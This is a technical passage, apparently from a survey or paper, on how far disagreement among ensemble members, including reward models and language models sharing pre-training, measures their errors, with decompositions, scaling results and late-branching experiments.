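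Neyshabur and colleagues generally found no barrier between fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch. The barriers were only slightly smaller when two networks trained from scratch started from identical random weights and differed only in the randomness of training. Identical starting weights are therefore not enough to keep networks in one basin, and pre-training must have moved the weights to a place from which later training runs diverge less. Distance doesn't explain the result, since on X-rays the fine-tuned pairs and the pairs trained from scratch were almost equally far apart.

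*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model that links images to text. Copies fine-tuned on different tiny training sets had no loss barriers between them, and networks partway along the line between two copies' weights had a lower loss than either copy. Averaging two identical networks gains nothing, so the copies must have differed in some useful way.

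### BERT copies that generalise differently

The evidence from language models is less clear. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples, as in an ensemble whose members all train on the same data.

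On new examples like those in the training data, all 100 copies had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, there were 6,526 that every copy got right and 526 that every copy got wrong. Those 526 make up about a third of a typical copy's mistakes, although some of the official labels were arguably wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to catch the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another if the two contain the same words. In the examples below, the correct answer is always "no", and random guessing would score 50%.

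| Type of sentence | Example | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passive turned active | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copies differed enormously on the swapped sentences, so disagreement within an ensemble would have been a useful warning. But nearly every copy gave the wrong answer on the passives, so disagreement there would have given almost no warning. Copies of the same pre-trained model could therefore disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but only on some types of sentence. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would have varied even more if each had been pre-trained separately, but they did not test this.

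Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, ran the interpolation test on the same 100 copies. In contrast to the image results, they found large barriers between some pairs. When they grouped the copies by the barriers between them, two clusters appeared:

| | Larger cluster (88 copies) | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
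| Accuracy on sentences with the same words but a different meaning | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The copies in the smaller cluster behaved more as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, though they still relied on the shortcut most of the time. Longer training didn't bring the clusters together. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, copies near the border sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those well inside either cluster moved further in. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 copies shared one basin, and the remaining copy generalised best to new kinds of sentence.

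Reordered hidden units, as in the tiny network above, probably do not explain these barriers. Juneja and colleagues applied a method that searches for the best matching of units between two networks, and it left the units in their original order.

Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model can end up in a few different basins, so an ensemble may cover more than one. Small ensembles will often miss the rarer basins. If each copy has a 12% chance of landing in the smaller of two basins, all five members of a standard ensemble will land in the larger one 53% of the time.

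The number of basins may depend on the pre-trained model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, and its copies showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high. The fine-tuning method matters too. Juneja and colleagues found that training the head alone before training the whole network shrank the barriers and made the copies more alike, which they warn would limit the benefit of an ensemble. Training the head first has this effect because, as in the fixed-feature case, it removes most of the initial random difference between copies, so they all begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Other methods instead push ensemble members apart during fine-tuning.

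Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, got results closer to those of the image experiments. They fine-tuned copies of T5, another Google language model, on the same implication task. Pairs of copies had no substantial barrier between them when they differed in data order, in random noise added to their starting weights, or even in which half of the data they trained on. However, the researchers ran each experiment only three times. If T5 had a small basin like BERT's, a random pair would land in different basins 21% of the time, so there would be about a 50% chance that none of three pairs did.

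Qin and colleagues found barriers between adapters, which are small modules added to a fixed pre-trained network, when they trained them from different random starts. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found the same for the small network that feeds image features into a language model. Barriers appeared between versions with different random starts, even when the training data was the same, but not between versions that shared a start and had different data. Starting weights evidently matter more than data in determining which basin a run reaches. This fits Gleave and Irving's finding that giving each ensemble member a different half of the comparisons made little difference. However, the hidden units of newly added modules do not share a common order, so barriers between the modules may partly reflect differences in order rather than behaviour.

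### Tests on larger language models

Many developers now combine fine-tuned language models by averaging their weights, which works only if the average stays in a region of low loss. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, gives the standard view that fine-tuning changes the weights slightly and leaves them in the pre-trained model's loss basin.

Wang's interpolation tests mostly support this, though they compare a pre-trained model with its own instruction-trained version, not two fine-tuned copies with each other. Models from four families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed no barrier, but Llama-3.2-1B, which had changed the most, did. Its loss rose by about 2.7 nats along the line, so the probability it gave to the correct next word fragment typically fell by a factor of about 15. The loss rose even more, by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, for two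 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had long further training on code or mathematics. Enough further training can therefore take a model out of its original basin, but ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared two copies of Qwen3-4B. They trained one by reinforcement learning and the other by evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Both methods raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 20.5% to about 75%. The two updates were nearly at right angles, and one was 87 times as long as the other, yet there was no barrier between the trained models. But the copies performed differently on other tasks. After training on four tasks in turn, the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 78.3% on a test of general knowledge and the other scored 73.8%.

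An ordinary ensemble trains every member by the same method, so its members would probably differ less than these two did. But the experiment shows that two copies can share a basin and still have different knowledge.

### Close weights and different outputs

In the fixed-feature case, if two heads both fit the training data, so does every head on the line between them, so the loss barrier on that data is zero. Yet the two heads can disagree by any amount on inputs outside the span of the training data. The interpolation test usually measures loss on familiar data, so it can miss disagreement on unfamiliar data, where it matters most for an ensemble.

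The distance between weights is also a poor guide, because the effect of a change depends on its direction. The shorter of Hoy and colleagues' two updates left 88% of the model's weights almost unchanged but more than tripled its accuracy on the puzzle. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by the same distance in different directions. Steps in random directions left benchmark scores unchanged up to a certain size, while a short step in the most harmful direction destroyed the models' abilities.

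In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 language tasks. Two copies gave the same answer on about 98% of examples when judging whether film reviews were positive, but on only 68% in a small test of cause and effect. Some of the disagreement on the cause-and-effect test probably came from runs that had trained badly, since accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 13 percentage points between runs. The low agreement is therefore not necessarily a sign of useful diversity.

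Similar features do not guarantee that networks share more of their mistakes either. Neyshabur and colleagues counted how often one network avoided the other's mistakes:

| Pair of networks | Share of one network's mistakes that the other avoided |
| --- | --- |
| X-rays, both fine-tuned | 21% |
| X-rays, both from scratch | 25% |
| Clip art, both fine-tuned | 16% |
| Clip art, both from scratch | 13% |

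On X-rays, the fine-tuned networks shared slightly more of their mistakes than the networks trained from scratch, as the conjecture would suggest. They shared slightly fewer on clip art, even though their features were much more similar. The networks trained from scratch were less accurate on clip art (about 58% against 74%), which alone would make their mistakes overlap more. Allowing for that, the two pairs were about equally far from making independent mistakes. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from the task, perhaps from images that are ambiguous or hard.

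Networks with very different weights can also behave alike, as the tiny network did when its units were put in reverse order. Wang shuffled the hidden units in one block of a language model, which left the block's outputs unchanged except for rounding error. But the cosine similarity between the block's weights and those of the instruction-trained version fell from about 1 to 0.002. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how undoing such rearrangements can reduce or even remove the barriers between separately trained language models.

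Language models pre-trained separately have different weights, but they may still make similar predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models pre-trained from different random seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged, and then, in all but the smallest models, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, so separate pre-training runs on the same text may produce less diversity as models grow.

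## Why members can agree and be wrong

An ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends only on its members' predictions, however similar their weights are. The estimate's quality depends on how the differences between those predictions relate to the truth. This relation is exact for two common measures of error.

### Squared error

Suppose M members predict f₁ to f_M for an input whose true value is y, and write f̄ for their mean. Then

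average of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)²,

or in words,

average member error = error of the mean + variance of the members.

To prove this, write each member's error as fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and square both sides:

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because f̄ − y is the same for every member and the differences fᵢ − f̄ average to zero, f̄ being the mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits the result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) shows that the same proof works when the members are weighted unequally.

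Take two ensembles of reward models that score a response whose true reward is 0.5:

| Members' rewards | Mean | Average member error | Error of the mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.257 | 2.25 | 0.007 |
| 2.0, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.04 |

The first ensemble's mean is 1.5 too high even though its members almost agree, while the second's is only 0.1 too high even though its members differ widely. Subtracting the standard deviation from each mean, as in the defence against reward hacking, would lower the first reward only to 1.9 but the second to −0.4.

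The variance does not depend on the true reward y, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) also points out. If the true reward were 2.0 instead of 0.5, the first ensemble would be exactly right and its variance would still be 0.007. Disagreement therefore sets a lower limit on the average member's error but no upper limit, so a small variance does not show that the members are accurate.

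When an ensemble has only a few members, some of the error in its mean prediction is due to chance. Suppose the training procedure produces members whose predictions have mean m and variance σ², and the true value is y. The expected squared error of the mean of M members is then (m − y)² + σ²/M. Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first, which is the error the members share.

### The effect of a shared pre-trained model

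The 2022 conjecture can be stated in the same terms. Split a member's error into three parts:

fᵢ − y = b + pᵢ + tᵢ.

Here b is the error that every model of this kind makes on the input, perhaps because the pre-training text contains little tax law. The term pᵢ comes from the accidents of the member's pre-training run, and tᵢ from the accidents of its fine-tuning. Suppose that these accidents are independent and average zero, with variances P and T. In a pre-train ensemble, both vary between members. In a fine-tuned ensemble, every member has the same p, so with many members the expected values are:

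| | Pre-train ensemble | Fine-tuned ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the members | P + T | T |
| Shared error | b² | b² + P |
| Average member error | b² + P + T | b² + P + T |

If b² = 1, P = 0.3 and T = 0.1, the members of both ensembles have an average error of 1.4. But the variance is 0.4 in the pre-train ensemble and only 0.1 in the fine-tuned one, because the fine-tuned members share a starting point, which makes P part of their shared error.

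If P is large compared with b², pre-training each member separately would make the uncertainty estimates much better. If b² is much larger than P, both kinds of ensemble will miss most of the error. This picture is simplified, because the random effects of pre-training and fine-tuning don't simply add together in practice, but it shows which quantities an experiment needs to compare.

### Predicted probabilities

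Language models and reward models predict probabilities, and developers usually score them by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. This irreducible loss, or floor, is the aleatoric part. The rest is the average KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones, which is also the error measure in the oracle test.

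In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) equate the loss above the floor with epistemic uncertainty, provided the model is well calibrated. A well-calibrated model can still lack knowledge. For example, a model that ignored the context and always predicted each word's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, and its loss above the floor would equal the information about the next word that it failed to take from the context. Miscalibration seems to matter little in real models. When the researchers fitted flexible corrections to the predictions of 45 public models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%.

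They then split the members' loss into two parts:

average member loss above the floor = spread + loss of the pooled prediction above the floor.

The researchers call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, because disagreement among the ensemble's members measures it. They call the pooled prediction's remaining loss the invisible part.

This equation holds for any way of pooling, because the spread is simply the average member loss minus the pooled loss. To compute the spread without knowing the outcome, one needs geometric pooling. For each possible outcome y, multiply the probabilities from the S members, take the S-th root, and divide by a number Z that makes the results add up to 1:

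q(y) = (q₁(y) × … × q_S(y))^(1/S) / Z.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

loss of the pool = average loss of the members + log Z,

so the spread is −log Z. The outcome has dropped out, just as y dropped out of the variance. Z is 1 when all members agree and smaller when they don't, so the spread is never negative.

When there are two outcomes, geometric pooling means averaging the members' log odds. In a reward model, the log odds that people prefer one response to another are the difference between the two responses' rewards. Averaging the members' rewards, as many developers do, therefore pools their preference probabilities geometrically.

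In the following examples, three members predict the probability that readers will prefer the first of two summaries. Losses are in bits.

| Members' predictions | True share of readers | Average member loss above the floor | Spread (visible) | Pooled loss above the floor (invisible) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
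| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The first row could be the tax post, where the pre-trained model cannot recognise that the summary is false. The members disagree by the same amount in the other two rows, but their pooled prediction is perfect in one and poor in the other.

Averaging the probabilities themselves makes the reduction in loss depend on which outcome occurs, so the predictions alone no longer determine it. Wood and colleagues stress that this is a reason to use geometric pooling for the decomposition, not evidence that geometric pooling predicts better.

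There is also a proof that no such decomposition exists when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose three members vote on a yes-or-no question and split two to one. Voting removes the third member's error if the majority is right, but overrules the only correct member if the majority is wrong. With the same split, voting can therefore either reduce the error or increase it.

### Why disagreement can correlate weakly with error

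These equations describe one input at a time. Ranking inputs by uncertainty depends on how the two parts of the error vary from one input to the next. Write V for the variance on an input and B for the shared error, so the average member error is B + V. If B and V vary independently, the covariance of V with B + V is just the variance of V, and the correlation is

corr(V, B + V) = sd(V) / √(var(B) + var(V)).

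This is 0.71 when B and V have the same standard deviation. It falls to about 0.36 when the standard deviation of B is 2.6 times that of V, and to 0.20 when it is 5 times that of V.

The match with the highest correlation in the 2022 experiment is an illustration, not a fit to the data. Gleave and Irving used a rank correlation and compared the variance with the error of the ensemble's pooled prediction. With many members, that error is the shared error B alone, and if B were independent of the disagreement V, the correlation would be zero. The positive correlation they found with 42 members suggests that B and V rose together to some extent.

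The correlation is weak here because B and V are assumed to be independent. If B were nine times V on every input, disagreement would account for only a tenth of the error but would rank the inputs perfectly by error. Disagreement can therefore be useful for ranking even when it misses most of the error, as long as it rises and falls with the part it misses.

A small ensemble also adds sampling noise to V. To see the effect on the correlation, suppose that members' predictions are normally distributed and that the standard deviation of V across inputs equals its mean. The noise then multiplies it by √((n − 1) / (n + 3)) for n members. Starting from 0.36, this gives:

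| Members | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 42 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 |

Adding members raises the correlation towards 0.36, the limit that B sets. The correlation could exceed this limit only if B varied less or the members' disagreement tracked B more closely.

### How much of the loss is visible

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the two parts in real language models. Their main ensembles came from Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, three families of open models whose developers repeated all of pre-training with different random seeds. They also paired models of similar size from two generations of the Qwen family and trained small models that read text one byte at a time. They tested the models on text from web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had already trained on it.

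Calculating the visible share, unlike the spread, requires an estimate of the floor. The researchers estimated the floor by fitting curves to the losses of models of different sizes and finding the level the curves approached. Their best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The upper end is the lowest loss any model they tested reached on this text, since the floor cannot be higher than a loss already achieved.

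With the floor at 0.334, the visible share in the repeated-seed ensembles ranged from about 5% for models with 7 million parameters to 15% for a pair of models with 6.9 billion each. These figures include a correction for the small number of members, which estimates the spread that an ensemble with unlimited members would have.

In these ensembles, 85% to 95% of the members' loss above the floor did not show up as disagreement between them, so b² was much larger than P. Shared starting weights cannot explain this, because each member was pre-trained separately. The members did share an architecture and a pre-training corpus, and either could be responsible.

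This limits how much of the problem the 2022 conjecture could explain, at least for predicting the next piece of text. A shared pre-trained model can still make uncertainty estimates worse by removing P from the disagreement, and members that branch late from one training run disagree less. But if several models of the same kind replaced the shared model, most of the error would still not show up as disagreement. The balance could be different in a reward model, where much of the error may come from fine-tuning on a few thousand noisy comparisons.

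### Disagreement in larger models

Less disagreement is not necessarily a fault. Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden units disagreed more than those with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks had a lower loss because its members were better.

Language models follow a similar pattern. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread falls roughly as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times as large therefore has a spread 17% to 37% smaller. The invisible loss falls faster in every family:

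| Family | Exponent for the spread | Exponent for the invisible loss | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters | Range for plausible floors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% | 12–23% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% | 10–20% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% | 11–23% |
| Qwen pairs | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% | 17–42% |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% | 11–25% |
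| Byte-level models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% | 11–14% |

Disagreement can therefore shrink while the share of the uncertainty that it measures grows. The smallest and largest Delphi ensembles are an example. Losses are in nats per byte, with the floor at 0.334:

| | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average member loss above the floor | 0.331 | 0.113 | −66% |
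| Spread (visible) | 0.031 | 0.016 | −48% |
| Invisible loss | 0.300 | 0.096 | −68% |
| Visible share | 9.3% | 14.4% | |

The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so size alone did not produce these changes.

How much the visible share grows depends heavily on the floor. With the lowest plausible floor, 0.260, the same measurements give shares of 7.6% and 8.7%, so it hardly grows. The share would fall with size only if the floor were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family.

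The projections to a trillion parameters are even less certain. They extrapolate to about 100 times the size of the largest repeated-seed ensemble and assume that the spread and the invisible loss each follow a power law. A power law for the total loss above the floor fits the existing data about equally well, but it cannot hold indefinitely because it would eventually put the visible share above 100%. Even if the projections are right, between two thirds and seven eighths of the epistemic uncertainty would remain invisible at a trillion parameters.

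Disagreement between members may fall slowly as models grow because some tokens, or word fragments, are hard to predict. It fell quickly with model size where the next token was easy to predict and slowly where it was hard, so hard tokens account for a growing share of the total. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs, where it can be several times its level on ordinary web text.

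### Averaging inside and between networks

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes a different way for disagreement to shrink. Suppose four members predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. If we pair 0.2 with 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.8 to form two smaller ensembles, their averaged predictions are 0.4 and 0.6. The overall mean is still 0.5, but the variance between the two ensembles is only 0.01. The measured epistemic uncertainty has fallen by four fifths, even though the four members' predictions haven't changed.

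The variance between groups of M independent members is the variance between individual members divided by M, so it approaches zero as the groups grow. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. In one experiment, he divided 24 image classifiers into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, disagreement between them fell and became slightly less useful for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

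Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network may itself act as an ensemble, since each layer adds up contributions from many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In a test with handwritten digits, the networks in ensembles of ten disagreed less as they became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also selected ten different sub-networks from one wide network and recovered much of the disagreement of a full ensemble. He cautions that this is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

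Grouping existing members lowers the visible share, while growth raises it. Grouping reduces the spread but doesn't change the pooled prediction, so the invisible loss stays the same. The larger language models had less spread and less invisible loss. Averaging inside networks might explain part of the drop in spread, but the invisible loss could only fall if predictions improved.

An ensemble whose members disagree less can still rank inputs by uncertainty just as well. In Kirsch's test with handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, but their disagreement separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better.

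Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested ranking more directly, using a stronger language model to estimate the members' loss above the floor at 1,280 positions in the text. In the largest ensemble they tested from each public family, the spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this loss, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. But in the small byte-level models, entropy did better than the spread at every size.

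These figures correspond to correlations of at least 0.52 to 0.73, compared with the highest rank correlation of 0.36 in the 2022 experiment. The tasks and measures differ, so the gap does not measure how much separate pre-training adds. The stronger model may also share mistakes with the members, the same weakness as the 2022 oracle. The best result came from the Qwen pairs, for which the stronger model was also a Qwen model. Still, the results show that shared error and disagreement are not independent in these ensembles. Disagreement can help identify where the loss is high even when it greatly understates the size of the loss.

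### Other uncertainty methods and fine-tuning data

Disagreement does not always decline with model size. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement in image classifiers, mostly by methods that produce varied predictions from one trained network. In vision transformers, disagreement fell slowly with size, with exponents below 0.2. In ResNets, it stayed roughly flat under one method and rose under another. A trend in disagreement can therefore reflect the method used as much as what the model has learned. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues interpret these trends as describing only visible uncertainty, since none of the methods can measure an error that all the predictions share.

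Rosso and colleagues also tested Phi-2, a language model they fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. They estimated how far the values in those matrices could vary while still fitting the data. Their estimates of epistemic uncertainty about the task stayed flat however much of the fine-tuning data they used, even though more data should reduce it. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data being tiny compared with the pre-training data.

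That explanation is close to Gleave and Irving's conjecture, but the experiment did not include several pre-trained models or a model without pre-training. It also examined variation around a single fine-tuned solution, which may be narrower than the variation between separately fine-tuned members. The flat estimates could therefore come from the pre-trained model, the small number of trainable weights, or the method of estimating uncertainty.

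## How much disagreement is lost when members share training

Ensemble members that share a pre-trained model lose the differences that separate pre-training would have given them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used late branching to measure how much is lost. They trained one language model partway, copied it, and continued training the two copies separately.

### The branching experiment

They trained small byte-level models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models had 0.8 to 170 million parameters, so it was affordable to train each size several times. For each size, the procedure was:

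1. Train a parent model on 200 bytes of text per parameter, saving a copy after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter. These points are 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the way through training.
2. Continue each saved copy to the end as a separate model, called a branch. A branch trains on the same remaining text as the parent, but in a different order.
3. Train an independent model with different random starting weights and its own order for all the text.
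4. Measure the spread (the average loss of two models minus the loss of their pooled prediction) between the parent and each branch, and between the parent and the independent model.

Dividing a branch's spread by the independent model's spread gives the share that survives. On held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, the results were:

| Parameters | Independent spread (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Kept after sharing 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
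| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 million | 76.7 | 104% | 97% | 72% | 28% |
| 2.7 million | 60.7 | 90% | 84% | 66% | 25% |
| 6.3 million | 51.2 | 95% | 89% | 70% | 28% |
| 21 million | 43.9 | 94% | 87% | 69% | 31% |
| 50 million | 40.0 | 93% | 85% | 68% | 32% |
| 170 million | 34.1 | 91% | 83% | 69% | 38% |

The independent spreads are twice the measured values, to estimate what an unlimited number of members would show.

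Models that shared their random starting weights and the first 0.5% of training disagreed almost as much as independent ones. Members therefore become alike by sharing what the model has learned, while sharing random starting weights has little effect, as Neyshabur and colleagues' results with image classifiers also suggested.

### The late-branching law

Write b for the amount of training before the branch and T for the total. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted this formula to results on recent web text:

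share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

If the models share half their training, they lose 0.857 × 0.5^0.445, or 63%, of the spread. If they share nine tenths, they would lose 82%, but this is an extrapolation because the latest branch shared only 62.5%. A separate fit to the FineWeb-Edu results gave nearly the same curve, with 0.846 in place of 0.857 and 0.467 in place of 0.445.

The exponent is close to a half, so the loss of spread grows roughly with the square root of the fraction of training that members share. Sharing four times as much training less than doubles the loss. Sharing just the first eighth of training already removes about a third of the spread.

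The fit is rough because each model size had only one parent, one independent model and one branch at each point, so one unusual run could shift a whole row of the table. The smallest model's earliest branch had more spread than the independent pair, presumably by chance, and the fit excludes that size. The researchers also found that the retained share depends on b and T separately, so the ratio b/T doesn't fully determine it.

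Model size also seems to matter. As models grew from 2.7 million to 170 million parameters, the independent spread fell from 60.7 to 34.1, but the spread of the latest branches fell only from about 15 to 13. The larger models therefore kept a larger share of the independent spread. If this continued, the law would overstate the loss in models with billions of parameters, but one pair per size is weak evidence of a trend.

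### Where the lost disagreement goes

Less spread could simply mean that the members have become better and have less to disagree about. That is not what happened here. For the models with 2.7 million parameters, the losses in bits per byte were:

| Pair | Average member loss | Spread of the pair | Loss of the pooled prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |
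| Branched after 62.5% | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |

The members performed equally well in both pairs. The pooled prediction got worse by as much as the spread between members fell, so error that would have appeared as disagreement became error the members shared.

However, even independent members shared most of their error. Using the researchers' working estimate of 0.593 bits per byte for the irreducible loss, about 6.4% of the remaining loss would appear as disagreement among an unlimited number of independent members. For the branched models, the figure is 1.6%. Late branching therefore removed three quarters of the disagreement, but the share of the remaining loss that does not appear as disagreement rose only from about 94% to 98%.

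### Savings in training work

Two independent models require 2T of training. A parent and a branch require T + (T − b), so the saving is half the shared fraction:

| Shared fraction of training | Training work saved for a pair | Spread lost, by the fitted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 6% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 31% | 70% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% (extrapolated) |

Adding more branches doesn't make up for the disagreement lost to shared training. When predictions are fairly similar, S members have about (S − 1)/S of the spread that an unlimited number would have. Two independent models therefore have about half of the full independent spread, while an unlimited number of models that branch halfway through training would have only 37%. Under the fitted law, two independent models have more spread than any number of branches that share more than about 30% of their training.

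A less compute-intensive use of late branching is to predict, before training independent models, how much they would disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest dividing the spread of a branched pair by the share that the law predicts will survive, though they have not validated this separately. For the latest branches, the FineWeb-Edu fit predicts that 32% survives, while the sizes in the fit kept 25% to 38%, so the estimates would have been between 23% too low and 19% too high. Even a perfect correction would give only the average level of disagreement.

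### Why later branches stay closer

A late branch has less training left in which to move away from its parent, and this alone might explain the result. The byte-level experiment can't rule this out because T was fixed, so a later branch always had less time.

In an earlier experiment on image classifiers, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained the copies for longer. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* describes how they split a small network into copies at different points in training, then trained the copies at a constant learning rate until the differences between their predictions levelled off. Copies that split later still ended up with more similar predictions. In those networks, at least, early training had limited how different the copies could become.

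The same experiment shows that disagreement within one basin depends on how much training the copies shared. The loss barrier between copies disappeared if they split after two or three of the 200 passes over the data. But splitting them even later made their predictions more similar.

Sharing only the very beginning of training may remove little disagreement, because separate runs learn similar things at that stage anyway. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models with different random seeds became more alike early in training and then diverged. The models converged faster on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content. Ensemble members that split off early could therefore still differ on rare and content-heavy words.

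### Correlation between final weights

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the final weights of each parent and its branches. They listed all the weights of both models in the same order and computed the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the lists:

| Weights included | Branch after 0.5% | Branch after 62.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.37–0.58 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Without embeddings, output layer and normalisation weights | 0.15–0.22 | 0.92–0.96 |

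Without the output layer, the normalisation weights and the embeddings (the weights that turn each input byte into a list of numbers), the correlation is much lower for early branches but almost the same for late ones. Groups of weights that vary widely can dominate the correlation, so the upper row makes the early branches look more alike than most of their layers are.

Models whose weights have a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 are still some distance apart. If two weight vectors have mean zero and the same length, a correlation of r means the distance between them is √(2(1 − r)) times that length, which is 23% to 35% for the latest branches. Fine-tuned copies that are at most 10% apart, as in the earlier example, have a correlation of at least 0.995. The members of many fine-tuned ensembles are probably closer to each other in weights than any of these branches are.

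### LoRA pairs

In another test, the researchers froze each parent after 62.5% of its training and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining text, with different random seeds and data orders. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are small trainable matrices. The rank is the number of rows in A, and a higher rank lets the adapter make more complex changes.

Both adapters start with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so both models initially make exactly the same predictions as the parent. They also begin by learning much the same thing. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradients for the two small matrices are

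GAᵀ for B, and BᵀG for A.

Since B starts at zero, A doesn't move on the first step. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, B becomes −ηGAᵀ, so the full matrix changes by −ηG(AᵀA). Averaged over random choices of A, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, so each adapter follows the same gradient G, restricted to its own random set of directions. The different data orders add some variation, but both adapters start from the same pre-trained model.

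The spread between the two adapters, as a share of the independent spread, was:

| Parameters in the parent | Rank 8 | Rank d/8 | Rank d/2 | Branch with all weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 million | 11% | 10% | 9% | 25% |
| 6.3 million | 12% | 12% | 11% | 28% |
| 21 million | 11% | 12% | 12% | 31% |
| 50 million | 10% | 12% | 14% | 32% |
| 170 million | 10% | 14% | 18% | 38% |

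Here d is the model's width, which ranges from 192 to 768. The adapters kept only 9% to 18% of the independent spread, less than half of what full branches kept from the same starting point. A higher rank always improved the individual models but didn't always increase the spread.

Although the adapters agreed with each other, at every model size and adapter rank their pooled predictions were less accurate than those of a single model that had continued training with all its weights. In the largest model, pooling two adapters gave a loss about 0.002 to 0.003 bits per byte lower than their average, but still 0.012 to 0.031 higher than the single model's.

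Some of this may be due to the training settings. The full branches kept their optimiser state, while the adapters started with a new one. The researchers also tuned the adapters' learning rate only on the smallest model in the table. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training fewer weights.

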